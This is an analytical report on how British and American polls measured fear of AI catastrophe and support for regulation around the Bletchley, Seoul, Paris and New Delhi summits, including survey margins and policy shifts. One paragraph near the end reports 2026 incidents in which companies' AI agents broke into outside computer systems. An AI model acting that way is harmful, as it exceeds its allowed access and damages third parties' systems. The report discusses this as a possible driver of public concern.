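# Public opinion on AI risk in Britain and the United States around the international AI safety summits

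## What happened at the summits, and how do polls measure fear of AI?

Four international summits on artificial intelligence (AI) took place between November 2023 and February 2026, first at Bletchley Park in England, then in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The British government convened the first to discuss the safety of the most powerful AI models. By the third, in early 2025, the American and British governments were talking mostly about growth, national security and competition. Over the same years, polling firms and campaign groups asked people in both countries how AI made them feel, whether it might wipe out humanity, and what governments should do about it.

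Politicians and pollsters use the word "risk" for anything from losing a job to human extinction. Catastrophic risk, the most severe kind, is the risk that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. To tell whether public worry about catastrophic risk shifted when governments changed their approach, one needs to know when those changes happened and roughly how small a shift a poll can detect.

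### Bletchley and Seoul

The AI Safety Summit met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Two days before it opened, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which instructed federal agencies on the safe and trustworthy development of AI. On the first day of the summit, the UK government (2023) announced that 28 countries, including the United States and China, had agreed on a joint text with the European Union.

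That text, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), is mainly about "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. The signatories saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", whether from misuse or from a failure to keep a model under control and in line with human intent. The declaration does not use the word "extinction", and the signatories took on no binding duties. In July 2023, YouGov had already asked American voters questions that explicitly mentioned extinction, for a think tank called the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which reported the results in *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI*.

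After the Bletchley summit, ministers told the UK Parliament that they had launched an AI Safety Institute, a government body to test models and study their dangers, and that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would lead an international report on the science.

The agenda had already widened by the Seoul summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), which lists safety, innovation and inclusivity as "inter-related goals". Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and the Chinese firm Zhipu.ai, made the firmest commitments, though these were voluntary. They undertook to publish their methods for measuring severe risks. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, they also agreed not to develop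 or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below set thresholds. On the closing day, 27 nations agreed to work on such thresholds themselves, for example for models that help someone build a biological or chemical weapon, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Rishi Sunak and Joe Biden were still in office, so innovation had joined safety on the agenda before either country changed its leader.

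### The 2025 policy shift

Labour won the British election of July 2024 on a manifesto that promised binding regulation for the handful of companies building the most powerful models. On 13 January 2025 the new prime minister, Keir Starmer, launched an AI Opportunities Action Plan. Starmer (2025), in *PM speech on AI Opportunities Action Plan*, praised his predecessors for founding the Safety Institute and said that his government would make the technology safe. He disagreed with them about the state's wider role, saying it should not "just focus on safety and leave the rest to the market". He also said that Britain would "test and understand AI before we regulate it". The plan focused on capacity. The Engineer's *PM outlines action plan for artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that the government accepted all 50 of its recommendations, with special zones for faster building of AI infrastructure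 and a twentyfold increase in public computing power.

A week later Donald Trump returned to the White House and revoked Biden's order on his first day. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it among 78 orders and memoranda, including some on border policy, climate and diversity programmes, so the revocation alone is weak evidence of what Trump thought about AI. The replacement, the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), is better evidence. In that order, dated 23 January, he made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and suspend, revise or rescind whatever hindered that goal.

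The AI Action Summit followed in Paris on 10 and 11 February. Vice President JD Vance opened his speech by saying he had come to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety. He then warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off (Vance, 2025, *Remarks*). He also said the future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", a line that headed the transcript (Vance, *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*). Shivaram (2025), reporting for the US broadcaster NPR, connected the speech with Trump's criticism of Biden's more careful approach.

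Sixty-one countries and regional blocs signed the Paris declaration, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, but the United States and Britain did not. The Americans reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateral cooperation and its references to inclusivity and diversity. The British government said it agreed with much of the text but found it unclear on global governance and thought it did too little to address hard questions of national security. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

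People who wanted stricter safety policy disagreed about what Britain's refusal meant. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact told the BBC that it risked undercutting Britain's credibility on safe AI. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, suggests nearly the opposite, that Britain may have been willing to defend the Bletchley legacy against a weak text. The refusal alone therefore does not show that Britain had lost interest in catastrophic risk.

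The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference, three days after the Paris summit. Kyle (2025) wrote to a parliamentary committee that the new name better fitted the institute's focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new team on criminal misuse and an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to help the economy. Computer Weekly reported that Kyle insisted the institute's work "won't change". According to City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy*, he also said in Munich that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic.

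These acts, from Starmer's speech on 13 January to the renaming on 14 February, make up the 2025 policy shift, in which the American and British governments turned from AI safety towards growth, security and competition. Commentators often call it the "vibe shift". It went further in the United States, where Trump withdrew an order already in force. Britain had no AI act to withdraw, and it kept its institute but put off passing an AI law.

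A minister had assured the UK Parliament that the government would still place binding requirements on the leading developers. But the bill was delayed by at least a year, according to Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill*, which cites a report in *The Guardian*. Ministers were planning a broader bill that would also cover copyright. By the spring of 2026, Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* criticised the government for producing neither a bill nor a consultation in some 20 months. The King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out the government's plans for legislation, came on 13 May 2026. The law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) counted 37 bills in it, but none was an AI bill, as IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* reports.

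The shift took place over 33 days, so polls from 2024 came before it and polls from March 2025 onwards came after it. *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does* (Perrigo, 2025) describes a much-quoted YouGov poll of Britons taken during the shift, on 16 and 17 January 2025, three days after Starmer's speech but before Trump took office. That poll therefore cannot serve as a clean measure of opinion before or after the shift.

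India hosted the fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. The word "safety" had not appeared in a summit's title since Bletchley. In the autumn of 2026, leaders of AI companies called for a slowdown, Trump resisted, and members of Congress put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI. All three would let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026), and none had become law by 4 December.

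### Panels, weights and margins

Almost all the polls on AI draw their samples from a panel, a standing pool of people who have agreed to answer surveys, rather than recruiting a fresh random sample. Members of an opt-in panel, such as YouGov's, are volunteers. A probability panel admits only people the pollster has selected at random from the population and invited to join. The Pew Research Center, a non-profit research organisation in Washington, runs one called the American Trends Panel. NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, runs another, AmeriSpeak, which supplied the respondents for the poll by the Associated Press and NORC (AP-NORC) reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026).

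Random recruitment matters for a subject like AI because people without internet access cannot volunteer for an online panel. Pew used to give these people tablets and data plans and now interviews some panel members by telephone, according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026).

Neither kind of panel yields a sample that looks exactly like the country, so pollsters weight the answers. If young men are 10% of adults but only 5% of respondents, each young man's answer counts double. The price is precision, and the American poll that YouGov (2025) conducted between 14 and 16 August 2025 shows how much. It had 1,128 respondents. With a simple random sample of that size, and an answer that half the public gives, the margin of error at the usual 95% confidence level would be

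1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,128) = 0.029, or 2.9 percentage points.

But YouGov's weights ran from 0.052 to 5.115, so one respondent's answers could count almost a hundred times as much as another's. A few heavily weighted people can then move the result, which makes the estimate less stable. The design effect is the factor by which weighting increases the variance of the estimate. For weights that average one, it is roughly one plus the square of their standard deviation. YouGov gives that standard deviation as 0.851, so the design effect is 1 + 0.851² = 1.72. The margin of error grows by the square root of this, 1.31, from 2.9 points to the 3.8 that YouGov published. The poll was therefore as precise as a simple random sample of about 650 people.

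The same calculation, run backwards from the published margins, puts other polls on a common scale.

| Poll | Panel | Respondents | Simple margin (points) | Published margin (points) | Equivalent random sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, US adult citizens, August 2025 | Opt-in | 1,128 | 2.9 | 3.8 | about 650 |
| AIPI, US voters, July 2023 | Opt-in | 1,001 | 3.1 | 3.3 | about 900 |
| Labow, US adults, September 2026 | Probability | 2,140 | 2.1 | 2.9 | about 1,100 |
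| Pew Research Center, US adults, June 2026 | Probability | 3,488 | 1.7 | 1.8 | about 3,000 |

A probability panel is evidently no protection against heavy weighting: the AP-NORC poll lost nearly half of its nominal size. The margins also need care when someone compares two polls, because both carry error. For two YouGov polls with margins of 3.8 points, the margin on the change between them is √(3.8² + 3.8²), about 5.4 points. For two Pew surveys at 1.8 it is about 2.5. A rise of four points could easily be chance in YouGov's American figures and would be hard to put down to chance in Pew's. (These are figures for answers near 50%. For an answer that 16% of people choose, the margin in YouGov's poll falls from 3.8 to 2.8.)

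This arithmetic doesn't account for bias. A pollster using an opt-in panel has to assume that, within each weighted group, people who volunteered think like people who didn't. YouGov weighted its August sample by age, education, race, region, past votes and several other traits, but not by attitude to technology, and people who fill in online surveys may well like technology more than other people do. If this bias were constant, the level of concern would be wrong in every poll, but the changes between polls would be roughly right. This is one reason to trust changes over time more than any single percentage.

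Measuring changes in opinion requires a trend question, which a pollster asks in the same words at several dates. Pew has the longest useful one on this subject: whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew asked it in December 2022 and then every summer from 2023 to 2026, so there are readings from before the Bletchley summit and after each of the Seoul, Paris and New Delhi summits. A reading from November 2021 is not comparable, because Pew then introduced the question with a sentence describing AI as programs that "learn tasks that humans typically do". A smaller problem is that the panel answered entirely online until June 2024, and Pew added telephone interviews later. The question also covers only daily life, not catastrophe. On extinction, YouGov has a question it labels as "tracking", about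 the most likely causes of the end of humanity.

### Who asks, and why

YouGov, a commercial company, publishes its own polls, which also advertise its panel, and conducts commissioned polls, where an organisation pays and chooses the questions. It finds the respondents for both, so its name on a poll does not show who wanted the answers. Even its own releases are incomplete. In the August 2025 document, YouGov notes that it did not report 66 other questions, and readers cannot tell whether any of them came first and influenced later answers. Pew does not sell surveys to campaigns or take sides on AI policy. It wants a long record of American opinion, so it has a reason to keep its question wording the same.

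When it launched in August 2023, AIPI said it wanted to "gauge and shape public opinion" and press lawmakers to act. Its founder, Daniel Colson, argued for a cautious approach with clear rules. The launch statement gives two different figures, 83% and 86%, for one of its main findings. In the same statement, AIPI acknowledged that AI was less salient than other political topics. Salience is how much an issue matters to people when nobody prompts them or when it competes with other issues.

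ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for binding law on the most powerful AI systems, has been the most active sponsor in Britain. It paid for the January 2025 survey of 2,344 British adults that Perrigo reported in *Time*. The results were released on 6 February, days before the Paris summit, alongside a statement in which 16 British lawmakers called for binding regulation. A campaigning sponsor can use a poll to support its cause without tampering with the sample, by choosing the questions, their wording and when to release the results. The percentages may still accurately reflect how people answered.

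The British government also pays for polls, including one by the firm Deltapoll. Ministers need such research to learn what voters will accept. But they also have a stake in the results, because they hosted the first summit and have since delayed the AI bill.

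## Did fear of AI catastrophe rise or fall with the summits?

Americans became much more uneasy about AI between December 2022 and August 2023, before the Bletchley Park summit, and their overall unease has hardly changed since. Their worry about human extinction, by contrast, fell by about ten points between the spring of 2023 and the end of 2024 and then climbed back, but the polls do not show that either change was linked to a summit. The British evidence is more limited, but there too the big rise came before Bletchley.

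### General unease in the United States

The longest record is the trend question that Pew Research Center asks about the growing use of AI in daily life.

| Dates | More concerned than excited (%) | Equally both (%) | More excited than concerned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 (different wording) | 37 | 45 | 18 |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 |
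| 12–18 August 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 |

If the earlier surveys were about as precise as the 2026 one, a change of 2.5 points or less between two surveys could be due to chance. Concern rose 14 points between December 2022 and August 2023, and no later change exceeded 2.5 points. The December survey began 12 days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The August survey ended 12 weeks before the first summit, at Bletchley, so the summit cannot have caused the rise.

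The "more concerned" share has been flat overall since 2023, but it has moved in opposite directions in two age groups. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that it rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026 among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. Margins of error are wider for single age groups than for the whole sample, but even with only 300 people in each group, the margin on a change would be about nine points, less than either change.

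These results reflect general unease about AI, since someone who fears losing a job to it gives Pew the same answer as someone who expects it to kill everyone.

### Worry about the end of the human race

YouGov asks Americans how concerned they are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth." *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), a one-day poll of more than 20,000 people, was the first in the series. YouGov repeated the question that November, 18 days after the Bletchley summit closed, and has asked it at least five times since. The percentages below combine "very" and "somewhat" concerned.

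| Dates | Respondents | Concerned (%) | Approximate margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46 | 0.9 |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43 | 2.8 |
| 14–18 March 2024 | 1,073 | 39 | 3.8 |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36 | 3.7 |
| March 2025 | 1,100 (assumed) | 37 | 3.7 |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43 | 3.8 |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 45 | 3.8 |

The margins rest on an assumed design effect of 1.7 for every poll. That is close to the 1.72 of the August 2025 poll and to the 1.65 implied by the weights that YouGov reports for April 2026. For the low point at the end of 2024 the calculation is

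1.96 × √(1.7 × 0.36 × 0.64 ÷ 1,110) = 0.037, or 3.7 points,

which agrees with the "approximately 4%" that YouGov published.

The fall from 46% to 36% is real. The margin of error on the change is √(0.9² + 3.7²), or 3.8 points, and the design effect would have to be about 12 for chance to explain a ten-point drop. The two 2023 polls covered all adults, while the later ones covered only adult citizens. But non-citizens make up fewer than one in ten American adults, too few to account for the whole drop.

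A bigger worry is that the question's position in the poll changed. In April 2023 it was the last of three questions, as YouGov explained that month. By April 2026 it was the thirtieth question in the published results, after others on deepfakes, harmful weapons, conscious machines and whether to trust military AI with deadly force. Respondents who have just thought about those subjects may well be more pessimistic. The polls from March 2024 onwards share many of their other questions, so comparisons among them are safer than comparisons with 2023.

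The recovery needs more careful interpretation than the fall because it is smaller and its start and end points both come from small polls. It helps to compare the poll results in pairs and look at what happened between them.

| Interval | Summit in the interval | Change (points) | Margin on the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to November 2023 | Bletchley | −3 | 3.0 |
| November 2023 to March 2024 | None | −4 | 4.7 |
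| March to December 2024 | Seoul | −3 | 5.3 |
| December 2024 to March 2025 | Paris, and the 2025 policy shift | +1 | 5.2 |
| March to June 2025 | None | +6 | 5.3 |
| June 2025 to April 2026 | New Delhi | +2 | 5.4 |

Only the rise between March and June 2025 exceeds its margin of error, and there was no summit in those months. That rise is weak evidence on its own, because rounding could have turned a gap of five points into six, and six comparisons at the 95% level have roughly a one in four chance of producing at least one false positive. Averaging pairs of readings gives stronger evidence. The two readings around the start of 2025 average 36.5% and the next two average 44%, a rise of 7.5 points with a margin of error of 3.8. So worry about extinction did recover, and by April 2026 it was within a point of its level three years earlier.

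The low point at the end of 2024 may be slightly too low, because YouGov's sample of 1,110 people may have been unusually optimistic about AI. Only 34% of them expected it to affect society negatively, against 42% in YouGov's March 2024 poll, and 28% of workers were worried about their own jobs or hours, against about 35% in YouGov's other polls. But a new sample in March 2025 gave nearly the same figure for extinction, 37%, so the dip is unlikely to have been due to chance.

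Those two low readings were also taken one before and one after the 2025 policy shift. Worry rose by one point between them, though it should have dropped if Americans had taken their cue from Vance in Paris or from Trump's new order. With a margin of error of 5.2 points, the polls rule out a drop of more than about four points but not a smaller one.

These before-and-after comparisons cannot isolate the effect of a summit. The polls were taken three to nine months apart, and much else happened in each gap. The gap that includes the Seoul summit also includes a British general election and an American presidential election. A summit might also have raised worry while other news lowered it, leaving the overall level unchanged. To separate the two effects, a pollster would need to compare people who had heard about the summit with otherwise similar people who had not.

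### Britain

YouGov has asked people in Britain to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. The share choosing "Robots/artificial intelligence" rose from 5% in 2016 to 7% in February 2022 and 17% in mid-2023 (YouGov 2023). Even if each poll had only 1,000 respondents, the margin of error on the last increase would be under four points, so chance does not explain the ten-point rise. AI still ranked well behind nuclear war (55%), climate change (38%) and pandemics (29%). When YouGov asked Americans a similar question in August 2025, 16% chose AI.

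Britons apparently grew more worried about nuclear war as well as AI over those 15 months. By YouGov's account, 43% chose nuclear war in the February 2022 poll, 12 points fewer than in 2023. This contradicts YouGov's statement that AI was the only cause to gain ground. Russia invaded Ukraine between the two polls.

A companion question about which threats the government should prepare for helps show how much of the change was specific to AI.

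| Government should have contingency plans for | February 2022 (%) | Mid-2023 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Robots or AI | 43 or 44 | 64 |
| Nuclear war | 79 | 88 |
| Asteroids or meteorites | 57 | 62 |
| Extreme seismic events | 61 | 64 |
| Pandemics | 84 | 87 |
| Climate change | 81 | 82 |

Support for planning rose for every threat, but by about 20 points for AI and at most nine for the others. (YouGov's two articles differ by a point on the 2022 figure for AI.) Only 27% wanted plans for AI in 2016, and support rose some 16 points from there before ChatGPT existed. Hardly anyone then thought AI a likely cause of extinction, so people can evidently want a government to prepare for something they don't expect.

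The Bletchley summit had no visible effect on British opinion. In the week of the summit, YouGov reported that 18% of Britons thought first of risks to humanity's survival when AI came up, while 50% thought first of everyday effects such as jobs. In May the figures had been 17% and 52%. YouGov found similarly little change on every question in the survey. However, the interviews may have finished before the summit began, so the poll is a better test of the preceding months of publicity than of the summit. Those months included Sunak's promise to look "very carefully" at warnings of extinction.

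By September 2026 British opinion was changing again. After a week of public warnings about AI, YouGov published an article headed *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. The same month, in a preview of the tenth edition of its Global Trends survey, Ipsos (2026) announced that British anxiety about technology had reached a record. Both concern general worry, and Ipsos's finding covers all technology, so neither is evidence that more Britons fear extinction.

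### Why worry rose, fell and rose again

YouGov pointed to two explanations for the 2023 rise: ChatGPT, and a statement by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The dates fit ChatGPT better. Pew found no rise two weeks after ChatGPT's release but a large one eight months later, once millions of people had tried it and the press had covered it heavily. The statement appeared at the end of May 2023, but 46% of Americans had already told YouGov in early April that they were concerned about extinction. They had heard similar warnings by then, because an open letter calling for a pause in AI development had been in the news since March. No earlier poll asked the same question, so it is unclear how much concern had risen to reach 46%, if it had risen at all.

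Warnings about AI can change people's views in experiments. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants, who were in the United States and Britain according to the University of Zurich, where both authors work. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read headlines about its present harms to society or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made readers more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, which worried participants much more than catastrophe did.

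Hoes and Gilardi controlled which headlines each participant read, so their experiments can show cause and effect, which the polls cannot. But they tested a narrower question, because participants were shown the headlines and answered soon afterwards. Outside an experiment, many people never read about a summit, and those who do may have forgotten it by the time they are polled. The experiments therefore make it plausible that a burst of warnings raises fear for a while, and they are consistent with a summit having no measurable effect on a poll taken months later.

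Fear also does not necessarily lead to action. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and struggle to picture exponential growth. They report that talk of nearer harms, such as damage to jobs, relationships and mental health, raises concern more. The paper comes from people at campaign and policy organisations who want the public engaged. It does not contradict Hoes and Gilardi, because it is about what gets people to act.

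Fading novelty may help explain the decline to 36%, but familiarity with AI does not reliably reduce concern. The share of Americans who had ever used AI tools rose from 51% in March 2024 to 59% in December, and using AI for everyday tasks may have made it seem less dangerous. Yet the share had reached 65% by April 2026, and by then worry had recovered. In the December 2024 poll, 49% of people who claimed to know a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% of the public overall.

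Fear for jobs does not explain the recovery well. YouGov (2025) found 35% of American workers concerned about losing work or hours to AI in June 2025, the same share as in July 2023, and the figure in April 2026 was 36%. The share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their own industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025, while worry about extinction was rising. Broader pessimism rose alongside that worry. The share of Americans expecting AI to be bad for society grew from 34% to 47% between December 2024 and June 2025, far more than the margin of error, and more of them became very concerned about deepfakes, dependence on technology and the loss of human creativity.

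Jobs matter more for general unease, particularly among the young. McClain and Park found that 71% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Among adults under 30, whose unease has grown most, the share rose from 61% to 73%. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports a Quinnipiac poll from March 2026 in which 55% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year. In Britain, an analyst at the Work Foundation, a think tank at Lancaster University, cited survey results in which 54% of adults were worried about employment, up 13 points in a year, and one in three thought AI could put their job at risk. But Lancaster University's *Public concern over employment and AI is rising* also attributes the worry about employment to redundancies and stagnating wages.

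The AI incidents of 2026, in which companies' own agents broke into outside computer systems, came too late to explain the American recovery. Most happened or became public after YouGov's poll at the start of April, when worry about extinction was already at 45%. They are a more plausible cause of the increases YouGov reported in September, but these also followed warnings from within the industry, and the polls cannot separate the effects of the two.

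Partisan politics may have affected Americans' fear of AI more than any single event. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Conservatives' concern had barely changed after 20 months of Trump's enthusiasm for AI. A separate poll that month, described in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), found that 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. Liberals may have come to distrust AI because Trump and his allies in the industry were promoting it. But the extinction figures are three years apart, so it is unclear from them whether the split opened with the 2025 policy shift or later.

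## Did the public want the rules that governments put aside?

Majorities in both countries wanted binding rules on AI before the 2025 policy shift, and they still want them. The gap between the public and the governments widened in early 2025 mainly because the governments changed their policies. American support for regulation seems to have grown during 2026, but the clearest measured increase is barely larger than its likely margin of error.

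### Britain before Bletchley and before Paris

The British government paid for a poll of about 1,100 adults in each of nine countries, which Deltapoll conducted between 9 and 13 October 2023. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation published the results five days before the first summit in *International survey of public opinion on AI safety* (2023). In Britain, 76% agreed that independent experts should test powerful AI to make sure it is safe, and 62% supported a government-backed institute to do the testing. Ministers set up such an institute around the time of the summit, so the public and the government were close on this point. But Perrigo notes that the institute had no power to make a company change or withhold a model.

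Deltapoll also asked whether reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Agreement ranged from 40% in Germany to 56% in South Korea, with Britain and the United States in between. No more than 13% disagreed in any country, so at least three in ten people in each took neither side.

ControlAI commissioned two YouGov polls that asked Britons about much stronger measures. The first ran on 18 and 19 October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit, and the second on 16 and 17 January 2025, about three weeks before the Paris summit. The table compares the results in ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023) and *2025 Poll Results* (2025). The 2025 figures on trust come from Perrigo.

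| Subject | October 2023 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid progress to superhuman AI | 74% for making its prevention a goal of policy | 73% for halting the quick development of superintelligence |
| Smarter-than-human AI | 60% for an international treaty banning it | 60% for prohibiting it |
| Harm caused by AI | 79% for holding technology companies liable | 82% for laws holding companies accountable |
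| Trust in technology chief executives | 12% | 9% |

The percentages are nearly the same in both years, but ControlAI describes the proposals differently each time. A treaty would also bind other countries, so someone who fears that Britain would fall behind might support a treaty and reject a national ban. The two figures of 60% therefore answer different questions and cannot show that opinion stayed the same. A large change is still unlikely, because the difference in wording would have had to cancel it out on three separate subjects.

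The drop in trust is hard to interpret. ControlAI says that the 12% had "much or little trust" in technology bosses. This must be a mistake, because about four in five supporters of each main party had little or no trust in them. If the 2023 poll had about 2,000 respondents and both polls had a design effect of 1.7, the margin of error on the change would be about 2.4 percentage points. Trust may have fallen slightly from an already very low level.

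The January poll is more useful for measuring what Britons thought of the law Labour had promised. It found 74% in favour of turning the AI Safety Institute into a regulator with legal powers, which Perrigo describes as a pre-election Labour pledge, while 87% supported making developers prove their systems are safe before release and 71% wanted a licensing system. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, told Perrigo that the government was sidelining its promises for "the shiny attraction of growth". He argued that Britain could regulate only the most powerful models and leave the rest of the industry alone.

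Starmer's case for moving slowly was largely economic, so it matters whether people still want regulation when it might leave them worse off. *UK Compass*, a report from late 2025, draws on a survey in which 2,774 UK adults had to choose between safety and economic opportunity on six subjects, including independent oversight, copyright and access to NHS data. They chose safety on all six, though only some of these subjects have much to do with catastrophic risk. The same is true of the subjects in a 2024/25 British survey by the research organisation NatCen, which covered uses of AI such as facial recognition by the police and the assessment of welfare claims. In that survey, 72% supported laws on the use of AI and 58% wanted an independent regulator. Britons who want an AI law may well be thinking more of uses like these than of superintelligence.

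Party made little difference in Britain, at least in 2023. More than 70% of Conservative, Labour and Liberal Democrat voters wanted policy to prevent a rapid jump to superhuman AI. Leave voters were more likely than Remain voters to support a treaty banning smarter-than-human AI (69% compared with 60%).

### What Americans wanted before 2025

Americans wanted AI regulated long before ChatGPT, so the Bletchley summit did not create the demand for rules. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022, updated into 2024) includes a Morning Consult poll from 2017 in which 71% agreed that there should be national regulations on AI and 14% disagreed. The polling group Data for Progress asked about a dedicated federal agency in March 2023 and again in September. Both times, 62% were in favour and 27% against.

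In AIPI's first poll, in July 2023, 56% of voters supported a federal agency and 14% opposed one. AIPI reports that in the same poll 64% wanted developers of advanced models to have a licence and undergo safety evaluations and independent audits, and 65% wanted proof of safety before release. A legally enforced pause on advanced research was less popular, with 49% for it and 25% against.

AIPI's launch statement gives two figures, 83% and 86%, for the share of voters who thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe. According to AI Impacts, 28% thought this extremely likely, 25% very likely and 33% somewhat likely, which adds up to 86%, so the higher figure is correct. The Washington Examiner's *Most US voters more ‘concerned’ than ‘excited’ about artificial intelligence development* also reported 86%. That figure makes the public sound surer than it was, because only 53% chose "very"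 or "extremely" likely.

AIPI's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* contains another error. It reports that 72% wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up, but those figures come from different questions. The split was 72% to 12% on one question and 82% to 8% on the other, which followed brief arguments. The error is small, and a large majority wanted to slow AI down on both questions, but AIPI's press releases are worth checking against the full results.

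When AIPI polled again in September 2023, 64% supported a government body to audit AI and 73% wanted companies held liable for harm (*Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm*). On 13 December, six weeks after Bletchley, 64% wanted the United States to require testing of the most powerful models, as the EU was about to do, and the same share wanted the government to be able to shut down the riskiest research in an emergency (*Voters Support Bringing EU-Style AI Regulations to the US*).

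Four quite different proposals, in three polls, each got 64% support. This may be partly coincidence, but it suggests that many respondents had no firm view of licences, audits or emergency powers and were expressing a general preference for caution. If so, the polls are good evidence that voters wanted the government to act, but weaker evidence of which measures they wanted.

### The California bill

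California was a better test because voters there could judge an actual bill. SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to follow safety protocols and would have let the state sue them for violations. In July 2024, 59% of the state's voters supported the bill, 20% opposed it, and 52% wanted Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it, according to AIPI's *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047*.

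Because critics objected to how earlier polls had described the bill, AIPI's director wrote a new questionnaire with Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who was sceptical of AI regulation. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* gives the results, from September 2024. Support was 62% and opposition 25%, although the question now included the argument that the bill would concentrate power in the industry and hurt open-source AI. Asked whose arguments they agreed with, 54% of respondents sided with supporters and 28% with opponents, compared with 57% and 16% in July. The fairer account of the case against the bill apparently won over some undecided people, but a majority still sided with supporters.

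Newsom vetoed the bill that month anyway. Fortune (2024) reported that he objected to its strict standards for "even the most basic functions" performed by large systems, and wanted a law aimed at high-risk uses. He had just signed 17 other bills on AI, so he was objecting to this bill's design rather than to regulation in general. Even so, the gap between American voters and the people governing them existed before the 2025 policy shift. Trump was still out of office, and Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed a bill that 68% of Democrats in the September poll supported.

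Opponents of the bill could cite one result in their favour. In a poll by Bold Decision (2024), 51% of likely Californian voters said the federal government was the best place to set policy on safe AI, and only 25% chose the state. When AIPI asked in September what should happen if Congress did nothing, 47% wanted California to take the lead and 34% wanted to leave the matter to Washington. Many Californians probably preferred a federal law but would accept a state law if there wasn't one.

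### After Trump's return

National polling shows the same conditional preference, which bears on proposals in Washington to override, or "pre-empt", state AI laws. In AIPI's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026, half wanted to let states regulate AI until Congress passes a law. Another 20% would let states set their own rules indefinitely. Only 16% of voters, and 20% of Republicans, would bar states from regulating AI at all.

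AIPI also repeated questions it had asked voters between 19 and 21 January 2025, around Trump's inauguration. Respondents chose between pairs of policies. "No regulation" would leave users responsible for any illegal use of a model and place no duties on its maker. The temporary "ban" would stop companies from building anything more powerful than existing systems until research had shown it to be safe. "Safety mandates" would let companies go on building but require them to meet safety and security standards. The January figures come from AIPI (2025).

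| Choice | January 2025 (%) | June 2026 (%) | First option's share among those who chose (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety mandates or no regulation | 73 to 7, 20 not sure | 78 to 8, 14 not sure | 91, then 91 |
| Safety mandates or a ban | 58 to 20, 22 not sure | 66 to 21, 13 not sure | 74, then 76 |
| A ban or no regulation | 48 to 18, 34 not sure | 63 to 17, 20 not sure | 73, then 79 |

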